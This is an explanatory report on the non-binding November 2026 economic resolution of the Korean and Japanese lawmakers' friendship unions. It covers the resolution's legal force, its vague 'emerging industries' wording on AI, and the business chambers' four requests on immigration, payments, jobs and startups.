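# The Korean and Japanese lawmakers' economic resolution of November 2026 and cooperation on AI

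## Who met in Tokyo, and what force do their resolutions have?

On 30 November 2026, about 120 South Korean and Japanese lawmakers met in Tokyo and adopted a special resolution on strengthening economic cooperation between their countries. They met as members of two friendship groups, South Korea's Korea-Japan Parliamentarians' Union and Japan's Japan-Korea Parliamentarians' Union. The resolution binds neither government. It was the first of its kind since lawmakers formed the groups in 1972, according to *South Korean, Japanese lawmakers adopt first joint economic resolution* (Ahn, 2026).

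*최태원 '한일 경제연대' 제안에 양국 의회 화답…54년 만에 첫 특별결의문* (박, 2026), an article on a Korean news site, describes the resolution more narrowly, as the first special resolution that the two unions have adopted at the request of business. This description is safer because trade was already on the agenda when Korean and Japanese lawmakers held one of their earliest meetings in 1968, and the unions' joint statement of 2022 had passages on energy and supply chains. The 2026 resolution was new in being a separate text on the economy, which the lawmakers adopted after the chambers of commerce of both countries had asked for their support.

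### The two unions

Korea and Japan normalised relations in 1965, twenty years after Japan's colonial rule of Korea ended. On 6 June 1968, nine Japanese and 22 Korean lawmakers met in Seoul to discuss trade, mutual security and the treatment of Korean residents in Japan, according to The National Interest's *Korean and Japanese Legislators Working Together* (2014). A friendship association followed in 1972, became a parliamentarians' league in 1975 and later took its present name. It has always had two nearly identical halves, and each is a union with its own chair and officers.

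Both unions are cross-party. The Japanese union includes the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and the Communists, whose leader, Tomoko Tamura, is an adviser to the union. This mix of parties has sometimes caused trouble. In 2010, after the Democratic Party of Japan took power from the LDP, the Japanese union was reportedly paralysed because LDP members did not want to give up the right to name its chair.

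Neither union is an organ of a parliament. The political scientists 具, 朴 and 田中 (2025) define a Japanese parliamentary league as a voluntary association that lawmakers form outside their parties, factions and committees. A single lawmaker can found one without registering it. Members pay dues, mostly deducted from their parliamentary salaries. Lawmakers can belong to a league without regularly attending it. When the LDP surveyed its lawmakers in 1994, the 109 who replied belonged to 82 leagues and regularly attended 22, on average.

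The Japan-Korea union was among the five most active leagues in nearly every year of the 1990s, according to a count of articles in the *Asahi Shimbun*, a national daily, by 具 and colleagues. Press coverage is a rough measure of activity, though, and a league concerned with Korea will make news whenever relations are bad. On the Korean side, The National Interest described the union as an independent entity whose government subsidy was roughly six times what the National Assembly's own exchange group with China received.

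The parliaments themselves deal with each other through separate channels. In September 2026, a delegation from Japan's upper house, the House of Councillors, travelled to Seoul at the invitation of the National Assembly's deputy speaker. The delegation held talks with him, called on the speaker, and met the Korean union separately, according to the house's official record of the trip, 参議院's *外国議会との交流（副議長班）* (2026).

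The two parliaments also had a standing forum, the Future Dialogue between the Parliaments of South Korea and Japan, which last met in 2018. The speaker of the National Assembly, Cho Jeong-sik, tried to revive it in the week before the unions met. On 24 November 2026 he asked Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, to support the idea, according to IANS's *South Korea's National Assembly Speaker discusses bilateral ties with Japanese PM* (2026). The next day he proposed it to Eisuke Mori, speaker of Japan's lower house, the House of Representatives. Mori agreed and called the forum the core of exchange between the two parliaments, according to the lower house's own account (衆議院, 2026), which gives no date for a first session. A revived forum would connect the institutions and not just interested members, but its conclusions would bind nobody until a parliament or a government acted on them.

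### The meeting of 30 November

The unions in principle hold their plenary session, the joint general meeting, every year, but politics has disrupted the schedule. They held the 44th meeting in Tokyo on 15 September 2023, according to Japan Press' *Japan-ROK, ROK-Japan parliamentarians' unions adopt joint statement* (2023). They planned the next one for December 2024 but called it off after Korea's then president, Yoon Suk-yeol, declared martial law. They did not meet again until 16 November 2025, in Seoul, according to Jiji Press' *Japan, S. Korea Lawmakers Agree to Boost Cooperation* (2025). The November 2026 meeting was the 46th.

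The 2026 meeting took place in the First Members' Office Building of the House of Representatives. About 90 Japanese and 30 Korean lawmakers attended, according to しんぶん赤旗's *長生炭鉱 協力継続へ* (2026), a report in the Japanese Communist Party's daily newspaper. Some of the work happens in subcommittees. In the one on society and culture, the Communist lawmaker Akira Koike spoke about Koreans whom Allied courts convicted of war crimes after Japan had mobilised them. The subcommittee on the economy, science and technology is the relevant one for AI and semiconductors. Joo Ho-young, chair of the Korean union, said that it would go on reviewing the chambers' proposals, as Lee (2026) reported in *Korea, Japan lawmakers pledge support for closer economic ties, ease immigration procedures*. At the same meeting the unions adopted a general joint statement that also covers history and security.

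Joo belongs to the People Power Party, Korea's main opposition party. His counterpart, Ryota Takeda, is an LDP member and former interior minister who succeeded former prime minister Yoshihide Suga as chair of the Japanese union in March 2026. Takeda therefore has a connection to his country's government through his own party, which Joo lacks. The Korean union's secretary-general, Min Hong-cheol, partly makes up for this because he belongs to the governing Democratic Party. He gave one of the keynote speeches in Tokyo.

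### What is binding and what is not

The lawmakers in Tokyo acted as members of voluntary groups. Neither parliament voted on the special resolution, and neither government is a party to it. The table compares the resolution with three kinds of text that people easily confuse with it.

| Text | Who adopts it | Force in Japan | Force in Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union resolution | Members of the two unions, at a joint general meeting | None in law | None in law |
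| Parliamentary resolution | A house of Japan's parliament (the Diet), or Korea's National Assembly | Political weight; a few exceptions, such as a lower-house vote of no confidence | Political weight; a few exceptions, such as a vote to end martial law |
| Treaty | The executive concludes it; the Diet approves it, and the National Assembly must consent to the more important kinds | Binds the state; most lawyers rank it above statutes | Binds the state; has the same effect as domestic law |
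| Statute | The Diet, or the National Assembly followed by the president's promulgation | Binds everyone under Japanese law | Binds everyone under Korean law |

Some parliamentary resolutions bind the government because the country's constitution says they do. In the early hours of 4 December 2024, during the crisis that prevented the unions' 2024 meeting, Korea's National Assembly voted to end martial law, and Article 77 of the constitution required President Yoon to comply. An ordinary resolution urging the government to act creates no such obligation, but a majority of elected members has voted for it, and ministers who ignore it may have to explain themselves to that majority. A union resolution has the backing only of the lawmakers who chose to join the union.

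Lawmakers also cannot turn their text into a treaty themselves, because in both countries the executive negotiates treaties. The chambers, for example, want the governments to explore letting travellers clear the other country's immigration checks before they board. If that meant stationing officers of one state at the other's airports, the two governments would have to agree on the officers' powers and probably change their immigration laws. A lawmakers' union can ask for this, and its members can vote for the legislation, but ministries handle the steps in between.

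### How a union's text can still have an effect

The most direct route is a members' bill, which lawmakers can introduce without waiting for the government. In Korea's National Assembly, this takes only ten members. In Japan, it takes 20 members in the lower house or ten in the upper house, rising to 50 in the lower house or 20 in the upper house if the bill would cost public money. The Korean delegation in Tokyo had three times as many members as it would need to introduce a bill at home.

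Passing a bill in Japan depends on the parties. Lower-house custom requires a party's endorsement before members submit a bill. 具 and colleagues, who interviewed a member of the Diet about how leagues work, report that a cross-party league usually discusses a proposal first, and its officers then press their own parties' policy bodies to take it up. Leagues have been behind enough members' bills that researchers speak of a league type of legislation. Takeda's position in the LDP is therefore more useful to the special resolution than the number of people who attended.

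Union members can more easily put questions to their governments. Ministers in both countries have to appear before parliament when it summons them, and members can also submit written questions, which the Japanese cabinet normally has seven days to answer and the Korean government ten. A union member who asks what a ministry has done about the chambers' requests at least gets an answer on the record. In Japan, members often ask such questions in the budget committees, where they can question the prime minister and the cabinet on almost any subject.

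Public funding is harder for the lawmakers to secure. The cabinet drafts Japan's budget, and LDP lawmakers do most of their bargaining before the draft reaches the Diet. In Korea, Article 57 of the constitution bars the National Assembly from increasing an item of spending or adding a new one without the government's consent. So union members who want public funds for a joint project, such as one in semiconductors, need to persuade officials first.

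The unions' main asset is probably their access to leaders. Takeda met Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, at the presidential office in June 2026, on his first visit to Seoul as chair, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Lawmaker Group Head, S. Korean Pres. Reaffirm Cooperation*. In January 2013 a Japanese delegation met the president-elect, Park Geun-hye, and within days the Korean union visited the new prime minister, Shinzo Abe. Such visits are most useful when the two countries' leaders avoid each other, because lawmakers can meet without anyone taking it as a change of policy. Takeda went further when he became chair, saying that parliamentary diplomacy must work on issues "that governments can't solve", according to Jiji Press' *Takeda Named Chair of Japan-South Korea Parliamentarians' Union*.

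The record gives little support to that ambition. When the unions met in Tokyo on 1 November 2019, relations were at a low point over compensation for wartime Korean labourers, Japan's tighter export controls and Korea's decision to end an agreement on sharing military information. The lawmakers urged their leaders to hold an early summit. They also wanted to offer remedies of their own, but Jiji Press' *日韓、早期に首脳会談を* (2019) reports a senior Japanese member's explanation that they failed because the two sides could not agree. Abe and President Moon Jae-in did meet in China that December, but both were there for a three-way summit with the Chinese premier, so the unions probably deserve little credit.

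A second case concerns legislation, which is closer to what business now wants from the lawmakers. In November 2022 the unions pledged, among many other things, to work to restore the honour of the Korean former war criminals, as Gong reported in *Korea-Japan Lawmakers "Strongly Condemn North Korea's Missile Provocations"*. These men served their sentences as Japanese subjects, and Japan later denied them relief because they were not Japanese nationals. The pledge kept the subject on the agenda but did not produce a law, and four years later Koike was still telling the subcommittee in Tokyo that one was needed.

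Both cases involve history, on which the two countries disagree, and the economic requests of 2026 are easier. Joo made this distinction himself. In his view, the hard issues call for calm management, while the two countries should move boldly and quickly where both stand to gain. It is reasonable to expect a union text to do more when the governments are already inclined to act. But anyone who credits the special resolution with a later measure will then have to show that the governments would not have taken it anyway.

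### Economic security

Economic security, a term that spans trade, technology and defence, means protecting a country's supplies, key technologies and infrastructure from disruption or from pressure by others. Japan has had a statute on it since 2022, which covers the supply of critical goods, the safety of essential infrastructure, the development of important technologies and the secrecy of sensitive patents. The unions adopted the term in their 2022 statement, where it referred to energy and supply chains.

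Lawmakers broaden it to cover whatever subject they are discussing. At a meeting of the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world body of national parliaments, in October 2026, the Japanese lawmaker Daishiro Yamagiwa applied it to undersea communication cables. He said Japan was working to reduce the risk of damage to them and to maintain its own capacity to supply them, according to 衆議院's *第１５３回ＩＰＵ（列国議会同盟）会議* (2026), the lower house's report on the meeting.

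Economic security and rational commercial interest do not always go together, according to JCIE's *第32回日韓・韓日フォーラム議長声明* (2024), the chair's summary of a forum of 54 Korean and Japanese experts held in August 2024. A company buys a chemical or a chip where it is cheapest, while a government worried about a blockade or an export ban may want a second supplier at a higher price. Participants discussed cooperation on supplies of semiconductors and critical minerals with this difficulty in mind. Korea and Japan both make chips and buy from each other, so the question for each is whether the other counts as a safe source or as another dependency.

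## What do the adopted texts say, and where does AI come in?

In the special resolution, the lawmakers promise to support cooperation in "emerging industries". The summaries of the pledges by Ahn, Lee and 박 contain no closer reference to AI or semiconductors, and they do not mention economic security. The joint statement of the same day covers a wartime mining disaster and the denuclearisation of the Korean peninsula, among other subjects. The two countries' leaders and chambers of commerce had already named AI as a field for cooperation.

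### The special resolution

The resolution's Korean title, 한일 경제협력 강화에 관한 특별결의문, means "special resolution on strengthening Korea-Japan economic cooperation". It contains pledges by the lawmakers and requests to the two governments. The three journalists describe the pledges slightly differently, and some of the differences change what the lawmakers appear to have promised.

Ahn writes that the lawmakers will use parliamentary diplomacy, meaning their own contacts with politicians in the other country, to expand travel and economic ties. 박 describes this as a pledge to expand personal and economic exchanges. Lee also lists exchanges of talent, which fits the chambers' wish for more young Koreans to work at Japanese companies.

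The versions differ more on the pledge about business conditions. In Ahn's version, the lawmakers want to make it easier for companies to do business in each other's markets. Lee and Park mention only a better business environment. The pledge Ahn describes would help a Korean software company that wants to sell in Japan, while a better business environment could mean a tax cut at home, which would do nothing for trade between the two countries. Ahn's version fits the resolution's title better.

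All three journalists mention emerging industries. 박's article uses the Korean term 신산업, literally "new industries", and gives no examples. Its list of pledges ends with 등, "and so on", so the resolution may contain pledges that the press did not report. Confirming whether the resolution names AI or semiconductors requires reading its text.

According to Lee, the lawmakers also urged the governments and "relevant institutions" of both countries to build practical cooperation steadily, on the basis of mutual trust and understanding. Ahn adds that they want both governments to take business into account. The request Lee describes is hard to refuse, and a ministry could claim to have met it by simply continuing its current projects. The lawmakers also promised to keep up their own dialogue with business in their countries.

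It is less clear how much of the chambers' joint proposal the resolution adopts. The proposal's four points concern immigration checks, digital payments, jobs and startups. Ahn writes that the lawmakers endorsed the proposal, and 박 that they accepted the tasks in it. If they endorsed every point, the resolution would be much more concrete than its general language suggests. But two of the people involved later spoke of the requests as work still to do, which suggests looser support. Joo promised further review of the proposals. Kim Jeong-il, the second of the two, is executive vice chairman at Korea's main business chamber, the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry (KCCI). He said the chambers would discuss the four tasks with parliament and government and try to turn them into results.

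Much of this coverage probably comes from the KCCI, which had campaigned for the resolution. 박 cites the chamber as a source for the account of the meeting, and the photographs in all three articles came from it. This does not make the summaries wrong, but it may explain why they cover the business request in much more detail than the lawmakers' own wording.

### The joint statement

The fullest account of the joint statement is in しんぶん赤旗, the Communist Party's newspaper, which quotes two passages from it but does not mention the special resolution. 박's article does not mention the joint statement, so neither article reports that the unions adopted two texts.

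One passage concerns the Chosei coal mine, which ran under the sea off Ube, in Yamaguchi prefecture in western Japan. The mine flooded in 1942 and 183 people died, 136 of them from the Korean peninsula. The passage refers to a January 2026 agreement between the two countries' leaders and commits the unions to cooperate further on recovering and identifying the remains, with respect for the dignity of the victims and their families and attention to safety and expert advice. The Communist lawmaker Akira Koike told the meeting that searchers had found the remains of only two people so far.

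This passage is more specific than any pledge the press reported from the economic resolution. It names a site and two tasks, and it refers to a decision the leaders had already made. The lawmakers could have done the same for AI, since the leaders had also put AI on their agenda.

The other passage confirms the importance of close coordination between Japan and Korea for the complete denuclearisation of the Korean peninsula and a permanent peace there. しんぶん赤旗 credits it to a proposal by Sohei Nihi, a Communist member of the upper house. The unions' 2025 statement had already called for close cooperation between the governments on complete denuclearisation, and Jiji Press reported that it also denounced North Korea's nuclear and missile development. The 2026 passage contains no such condemnation, although the rest of the statement may.

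Nihi belongs to the Communists, a small opposition party in Japan, but was still able to get a sentence into the unions' joint text. A lawmaker who wants the unions to commit themselves on AI could presumably do the same.

The keynote speeches quoted in しんぶん赤旗 kept to similar themes. Akihisa Nagashima, secretary-general of the Japanese union and a member of the LDP, said that the two countries disagree on some issues and therefore need to keep talking. His Korean counterpart, Min Hong-cheol, called for facing the past squarely and praised the 1998 declaration, in which Japan expressed remorse and apologised for its colonial rule. That declaration is a regular reference for the unions, whose 2023 statement marked its 25th anniversary, according to Japan Press.

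The 2026 joint statement could still contain an economic passage. A party newspaper reports what interests its readers and may have left such a passage out, and the unions' earlier joint statements had dealt with the economy. If the lawmakers named AI or semiconductors on 30 November, they may have done so in the joint statement rather than the special resolution.

### Who names AI, and in what words

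The special resolution is noticeably vaguer than earlier statements by other Korean and Japanese bodies. On 23 August 2025, after talks in Tokyo, Japan's then prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, and President Lee Jae-myung issued a joint press release, which the Japanese foreign ministry published as *日韓首脳会談の結果に関する共同プレスリリース* (2025). Its section on "future industries" lists hydrogen and AI as the first examples. The leaders also agreed to communicate more closely on economic security.

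A year later, at a meeting in the Japanese city of Sendai on 31 August 2026, the two chambers adopted a statement promising more cooperation in AI, semiconductors and clean energy, as 권 (2026) reported in *최태원 "한일 강점 연결해 더 큰 시장"…韓·日, 미래산업 협력*. They also backed the two governments' cooperation on critical mineral supplies, and the mutual supply of crude oil, petroleum products and liquefied natural gas.

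Officials held an economic security dialogue the next day that covered promoting advanced technology, according to The Korea Times' *Korea, Japan hold economic security dialogue to discuss nurturing advanced tech* (2026). In October they held talks devoted to AI. The table compares these texts and meetings with what the unions adopted.

| Text or meeting | Date | Who took part | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
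| Leaders' joint press release | 23 August 2025 | Japan's prime minister and Korea's president | Hydrogen and AI as "future industries"; economic security |
| Chambers' joint statement | 31 August 2026 | The two chambers of commerce | AI, semiconductors and clean energy as "future industries"; energy security |
| Economic security dialogue | 1 September 2026 | Officials of both governments | Economic security; advanced technology |
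| AI talks | 21 October 2026 | Officials of both governments | Frontier AI; AI safety and security |
| Special resolution | 30 November 2026 | The two unions | "Emerging industries", in press summaries |
| Joint statement | 30 November 2026 | The two unions | None of these terms in the passages that しんぶん赤旗 quotes |

The lawmakers probably had AI in mind. The leaders and the chambers had both used a very similar phrase, "future industries", as a heading for AI. Chey Tae-won, who asked the unions for their support on 3 November, chairs both the KCCI and SK Group, which owns the memory-chip maker SK hynix. On 21 November he spoke at the University of Tokyo about education for an "AI-native" society.

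The Japanese upper-house delegation that visited Seoul in September also discussed the direction of cooperation in AI and semiconductors with people from Samsung Electronics, SK Group and a Korean business federation, according to the House of Councillors (参議院). Joo, the chair of the Korean union, hosted a lunch for the delegation on the same trip and very likely knew about the subject.

The chambers' own proposal, however, suggests that "emerging industries" in the resolution refers mainly to young companies with new products, whatever their field. The chambers had named AI and semiconductors in August, but they left both out of the four requests they gave the lawmakers in November. The resolution's pledges match those requests quite closely. Expanding travel corresponds to easier immigration checks, better business conditions to digital payments, and exchanges of talent to jobs for young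 people. The remaining pledge, on emerging industries, would then correspond to the request for help for startups.

"Emerging industries" is broad enough for both readings. A lawmaker promoting a joint project on AI chips can cite the resolution, and so can one who prefers hydrogen or biotechnology. The phrase does not give AI priority over other new industries. It is also of little use to a union member questioning a minister, because a ministry can answer a question about emerging industries without mentioning AI.

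It is easier to understand why the summaries don't mention economic security. The pledges on travel and business conditions would lower barriers between the two countries, while economic security policies sometimes raise them, for example by screening foreign investors or restricting exports of sensitive technology. Business had asked the lawmakers for lower barriers. The unions had used the term "economic security" in 2022, so nothing suggests that they avoided it on principle.

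### In what sense the resolution is a first

Lee, like Ahn, makes the broader of the two claims, that the resolution was the unions' first to call for closer economic ties, rather than their first to do so at the request of business. The broader claim may have arisen because Korean headlines left out the request from business and others then shortened the claim further. The headline of 박's article calls the text the first special resolution in 54 years, and the request from business appears only in the body. 송's *주호영 의원, 한일의원연맹 54년 만에 첫 경제협력 특별결의 이끌어* (2026), from the news agency Newspim, also leaves the request out of its headline, which credits Joo with bringing about the unions' first special resolution on economic cooperation. The opening paragraph specifies that it was the first at the request of business.

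The broader claim can be true only of separate texts, because the unions' joint statements had already covered the economy several times, in different ways.

The unions' 2019 joint statement, issued seven years before the special resolution, listed Japan's tighter export controls as one of three pending issues, according to Jiji Press. The two countries were in dispute over these controls, which had begun with materials that Korean companies needed to make chips and displays.

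By 2022 the unions were writing about energy and supply chains as matters of shared interest. The subjects of their 2025 meeting included diplomacy, security, the economy and culture, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese, S. Korean Lawmaker Groups Hold Joint Meeting* (2025). The statement from that meeting promised to raise cooperation to a new height in all areas, which would include technology only because the promise was so general.

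A separate economic resolution allows the lawmakers to agree on trade and travel without first agreeing about history. A joint statement has to address North Korea, the Chosei mine and any other subjects the members want to include, and a disagreement over history can delay the whole document or dominate press coverage of it.

The narrower claim, about the request from business, has better support because 박 and 송 both make it. Even if it is true, the unions may have adopted earlier special resolutions on other subjects, or on the economy at their own initiative. According to Lee, this was also the first time the KCCI had joined with a foreign counterpart to submit policy recommendations to lawmakers.

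### What is missing

The pledges and requests in the press summaries have no budget or deadline, and they do not name a project, company or technology. The lack of a budget is unsurprising, because lawmakers' unions have no money of their own to give to industry. But the lawmakers could easily have set a deadline, for instance by asking both governments to report on progress before the next joint general meeting.

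The chambers' August statement is also non-binding, but it is much more detailed than the lawmakers' resolution. It refers to energy products that the two countries could supply to each other, larger stockpiles, and the 2027 horticultural exhibition in Yokohama as an occasion for joint work on green technology. The chambers can be this specific because they speak for companies that know what they want to trade. The lawmakers' group is cross-party, so its wording has to suit members from the LDP to the Communists, any of whom might object to an added detail.

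The lawmakers do not appear to have created a new body to follow up on the resolution. The review that Joo promised falls to the existing subcommittee on the economy, science and technology, which could take up AI without a new mandate. The promised dialogue with business has no announced schedule or format.

The summaries also do not mention AI safety, meaning the prevention of serious harm from AI systems. It would have been an unusual subject for a resolution that business had requested to ease trade and travel. The two governments discuss it in separate AI talks. In Seoul on 21 October 2026, officials covered the response to frontier AI (the most advanced systems) and the governance of AI, including its safety and security, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *日韓、AI協議の2回目をソウルで開催 総務・経産・文科などの関係者も出席*. They referred in particular to the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of rich democracies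 began in 2023 to agree on common rules for developers of advanced AI. The officials agreed to keep meeting regularly. Union members who want a say in those talks can already question the ministers responsible, so they do not need the special resolution to mention AI safety.

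## What did business ask for, and how did it win the lawmakers' support?

The two chambers of commerce asked the lawmakers for quicker immigration checks, wider acceptance of payment apps, more openings for young Koreans at Japanese companies and more help for startups. AI was not one of the four headings. The Korean chamber's chairman, Chey Tae-won, also asked for the special resolution when he met the chairs of both unions early in November 2026, as 서 (2026) reported in *한일 경제계 "입국심사 간소화·청년 채용 확대" 양국 국회에 첫 공동건의*, citing the KCCI. The unions adopted the resolution later that month.

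### The case for economic solidarity

Chey has argued since 2023 for what he calls economic solidarity between Korea and Japan. In Sendai in August 2026, he described it as the two countries building a larger market and industrial ecosystem together, according to *최태원 "韓日 합치면 6조달러 시장…더 큰 산업생태계 만들자"* (서 and 임, 2026).

Chey said companies could once compete anywhere with good technology and good products, but now market size, supply chains, energy and raw materials matter as well. The world is splitting into trading blocs while demand at home is shrinking. He also believes the Korean and Japanese economies now complement each other more than they compete, so each could give the other's companies room to grow.

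His other argument concerns ageing. On 30 August he told a new joint committee on low birth rates that the two countries should form an "economic community", as 설 (2026) reported in *최태원 "韓日 경제공동체 만들어야"⋯저출산 공동 대응 제안*. Young people could work in either country, and companies would jointly test care robots and medical AI and set standards for them. A survey of 4,000 people aged 20 to 39, published the same day, partly supports this. Respondents most often named stable jobs and incomes as the condition for marriage, at 51.8% in Korea and 41.1% in Japan. But jobs in the other country may not help, since people who move abroad for work may find it harder to settle down.

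In Sendai, Chey put the two countries' combined GDP at more than 6 trillion dollars, which the headline of 서 and 임's article presents as a market. In June he had spoken in Tokyo of a 7-trillion-dollar economic zone, according to 전 (2026), in *최태원, 도쿄서 한일 '7조달러 경제권' 꺼냈다...AI·에너지 협력 빅텐트 제안*. The lower figure fits the usual estimates of a little over 4 trillion dollars for Japan and a little under 2 trillion for Korea. But GDP measures everything a country produces, including rents, hospital care and government services that foreign companies rarely supply. The market that closer integration could open is much smaller, and Korean and Japanese companies already sell in part of it.

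On 3 November Chey told a forum in Seoul that growth and cost savings could produce synergies worth more than 1 trillion dollars. That is about a sixth of the two countries' combined GDP. *최태원, 한일 '1조달러 시너지' 제안..."이제 함께 건널 때"* (전, 2026) gives no calculation for the figure and no period for the gains.

*South Korea, Japan tourism industries call for national ID travel pilot program* (Ko, 2026) reported an estimate from the KCCI's own tourism forum in June that a Schengen-style agreement, which would remove routine passport checks between the two countries, could raise growth by 0.11 percentage points. Even if this applied to both economies, it would add only about 7 billion dollars in a year. Reaching a trillion dollars would take roughly 150 measures of that size, or many years.

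### Chey's own interest

Chey has a commercial interest in much of what he proposes. He chairs SK Group, which has large energy and telecommunications businesses and includes SK hynix, a maker of memory chips for AI systems. AI, chips and energy costs, three of the subjects he raises most often, all affect the group's business. Cheaper energy or closer ties with Japanese chip suppliers would help SK even if they did not help Korea or Japan as a whole.

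He also chairs the Chey Institute for Advanced Studies, which organises much of the discussion of his idea. It co-hosted a conference on economic solidarity in Seoul on 12 November. Six days later, the institute and the *Yomiuri Shimbun*, a Japanese daily, launched a private platform on economic security and future industries, according to 이데일리's *최태원 '한일 경제공동체' 구상 첫발* (2026). The lawmakers therefore heard about economic solidarity from a man who represented Korean business, headed a company that could gain from it and sponsored research on it.

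The four requests have less to do with SK. Airlines and hotels would gain most directly from easier travel, and they took part in the campaign. Korean Air's vice chairman, Woo Kee-hong, heads the KCCI's committee on culture and tourism, and the head of Lotte's hotel business attended its June forum, according to a photo caption in 뉴스웨이 (2026).

### What economists make of it

Most academics who have discussed the idea favour closer ties, though several of them work with business organisations. The economist Yukiko Fukagawa teaches at Waseda University and leads research at the policy institute of Keidanren, Japan's federation of large companies. In *日韓における新たな経済通商協力の可能性と課題* (深川, 2026), she attributes the countries' shared interests to economic rather than political causes. Korean incomes have caught up with Japan's, both populations are ageing, the two markets have become more alike, and the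 countries compete less in global manufacturing than they once did.

This supports Chey's claim that the two economies are complementary better than his GDP figure does. But the claim fits some industries less well. In flash memory, which stores data in phones and data centres, Japan's Kioxia still competes with Samsung and SK hynix.

In *Proposal for Japan-Korea Economic Partnership Framework* (Kim, 2025), a presentation at a Japanese government research institute, the Seoul National University economist Byung-Yeon Kim proposes a partnership that would cover security as well as the economy. Yul Sohn, a professor at Yonsei University, proposed a timetable at the 12 November conference, according to *최태원, 한일경제연대 '3·5·10년' 구상 제시…'빅텐트' 추진* (권, 2026). The two countries would cooperate issue by issue until 2031, declare a comprehensive economic partnership between 2032 and 2036, and conclude a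 treaty on an economic community between 2037 and 2045.

So even a supporter expects the full version to take about two decades. 권's account of the conference includes no estimate of the costs, and it doesn't identify which companies and workers would lose from stronger competition. Because Chey's trillion dollars covers only the gains, it is hard to judge whether economic solidarity would be worth the costs.

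### From Sendai to Tokyo

The heads of the two chambers have been meeting since 1985. In December 2025, on the Korean island of Jeju, they discussed economic solidarity as an answer to problems both economies face, according to The Korea Times' *Biz leaders of Korea, Japan call for deeper ties* (2025). In January 2026, a committee of the Korea International Trade Association and a Japanese partner also issued a joint statement on industrial cooperation in the age of AI, according to Financial News' *Korean and Japanese Business Communities Issue Joint Statement* (2026).

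Sixteen business people from Korea and 12 from Japan took part in the Sendai meeting on 31 August. The Korean side included people from SK, Hyundai Motor and Korean Air, and the heads of regional chambers. The joint statement promised more cooperation on AI, semiconductors and clean energy. A panel also discussed joint research in advanced industries and common technical standards, according to 권. Some participants wanted to bring in regional companies, smaller firms and research institutes, because large companies and central governments had dominated cooperation until then. Chey suggested that the two countries share AI data to help shape global standards, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's biz lobby group chief calls for stronger economic ties with Japan* (2026).

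The important outcome of Sendai for the unions was that Chey and his Japanese counterpart, Ken Kobayashi, agreed to take a joint proposal to the lawmakers of both countries.

The large-business federations, Keidanren and the Federation of Korean Industries, held their own meeting in Seoul on 23 October, where AI was more prominent. Participants wanted the two countries to work together on international rules for AI and cross-border data, according to 김 (2026), in *한일 경제계 "신시장·신산업으로 새로운 60년 개척"*. Korea's industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, suggested cooperation on physical AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. The federations also supported Korea's entry into the CPTPP, the trans-Pacific trade agreement that includes Japan, and agreed to expand cooperation on AI and chips, according to 이데일리's *한일 경제계, CPTPP 가입 지지…AI·반도체·에너지 협력 확대* (2026). President Lee Jae-myung called for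 closer economic cooperation with Japan the same day, according to The Korea Herald's *Lee calls for closer S. Korea-Japan supply chain cooperation* (2026).

Chey appealed to the lawmakers at the Seoul forum on 3 November. He said that relations would have their ups and downs and that cooperation needed something to keep it going through them. The export-control dispute of 2019 had given him reason to worry about politics. He said support from all parties in both parliaments would let governments and companies try bolder things with more confidence. He also said that business was building a digital platform where companies could see existing joint projects and avoid duplicating them.

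On 30 November Kim Jeong-il of the KCCI and Hitoshi Ito, executive managing director of the Japanese chamber, handed the joint proposal to Joo Ho-young and Ryota Takeda. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea, Japan business leaders urge lawmakers to ease immigration procedures* that Takeda promised to do his utmost to keep economic cooperation from being "swayed by political circumstances". This promise was very close to what Chey had asked for. According to 서, Joo said the economic subcommittee would keep checking how far the proposals had been carried out, a firmer promise than the further review that Lee reports.

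The lawmakers probably agreed so readily because they were asked for little. Chey wanted a text that the unions could adopt on their own authority, and the chambers added four practical tasks, none of which required the lawmakers to find money that day. Korea's president had also just spoken in favour of closer economic ties, so supporting them carried little political risk. The campaign deserves credit for the resolution, but much of the goodwill behind it already existed.

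### The four requests

**Immigration.** The chambers want both countries to reopen special immigration lanes for each other's citizens and keep them open permanently. They also want the governments to consider preclearance, meaning immigration checks before boarding.

The chambers cite 15 million visits a year between the two countries. President Lee put the figure at 13 million in May 2026, in remarks published by Korea's presidential office. Travel may have grown since then, or the chambers may have rounded up. Both figures appear to count trips, so someone who makes five trips a year is counted five times. They show that many travellers could benefit, but they don't measure how long people wait.

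The trial that the chambers cite was modest. It ran from 1 to 30 June 2025, for the 60th anniversary of diplomatic relations. It covered only flights arriving between 9 am and 4 pm at Haneda's Terminal 3 and Fukuoka in Japan and at Gimpo and Gimhae in Korea, according to the Japanese government's notice, *日韓双方における入国手続の円滑化措置の実施* (2025). Travellers had to have visited the other country within the past year and registered before boarding. In Japan, staff then directed them to a priority lane at some of the booths for foreigners, so they had a shorter queue but still went through inspection.

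The KCCI says feedback was positive, but the press reports don't include the number of users or minutes saved. The trial left out first-time visitors. It also did not cover Incheon and Narita, the main international airports of Seoul and Tokyo, where permanent lanes would be a much larger undertaking. Korea has some relevant experience because its justice ministry has tested faster entry for foreign business travellers and discussed the results with business groups in December 2025, according to the ministry's *MOJ and Business Associations Hold Roundtable on Streamlined Entry Program* (2025).

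**Digital payments.** The chambers asked for more shops and public transport to let Korean and Japanese visitors to each other's countries pay with the apps they use at home. In a QR payment, the customer or the shop scans a code, the two payment companies exchange the details, and the money leaves the customer's account in her own currency. Shops are easier to add than public transport, because companies can connect their networks by contract. Fare gates in both countries mostly read contactless cards, so transport operators might need new equipment. The chambers argued for this on grounds of convenience, and the press reports include no figures to support it.

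The chambers want more internships for Korean students at Japanese companies, more recruitment fairs and more job events that link regions of the two countries. They cite 2.2 job openings per jobseeker in Japan, compared with 0.36 in Korea.

Lee gives these ratios without naming the statistics behind them. Japan's best-known ratio, of all open vacancies to all registered jobseekers, was about 1.2 in 2025. The ratio of new vacancies to new jobseekers was above 2, so the chambers probably used that one. The Korean figure resembles the labour ministry's monthly ratio of new vacancies to new applicants at its public job service. If both guesses are right, the chambers compared equivalent measures.

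The ratios are still a poor guide to a Korean student's job prospects. They cover all ages and occupations, and Japan's shortages are worst in fields such as care and construction, while office jobs have more applicants than vacancies. Large companies in both countries also recruit most of their graduates directly, outside the public job services. The figures support the view that Japan is generally short of workers and Korea is short of jobs, but the gap between the two countries could be much smaller for graduates.

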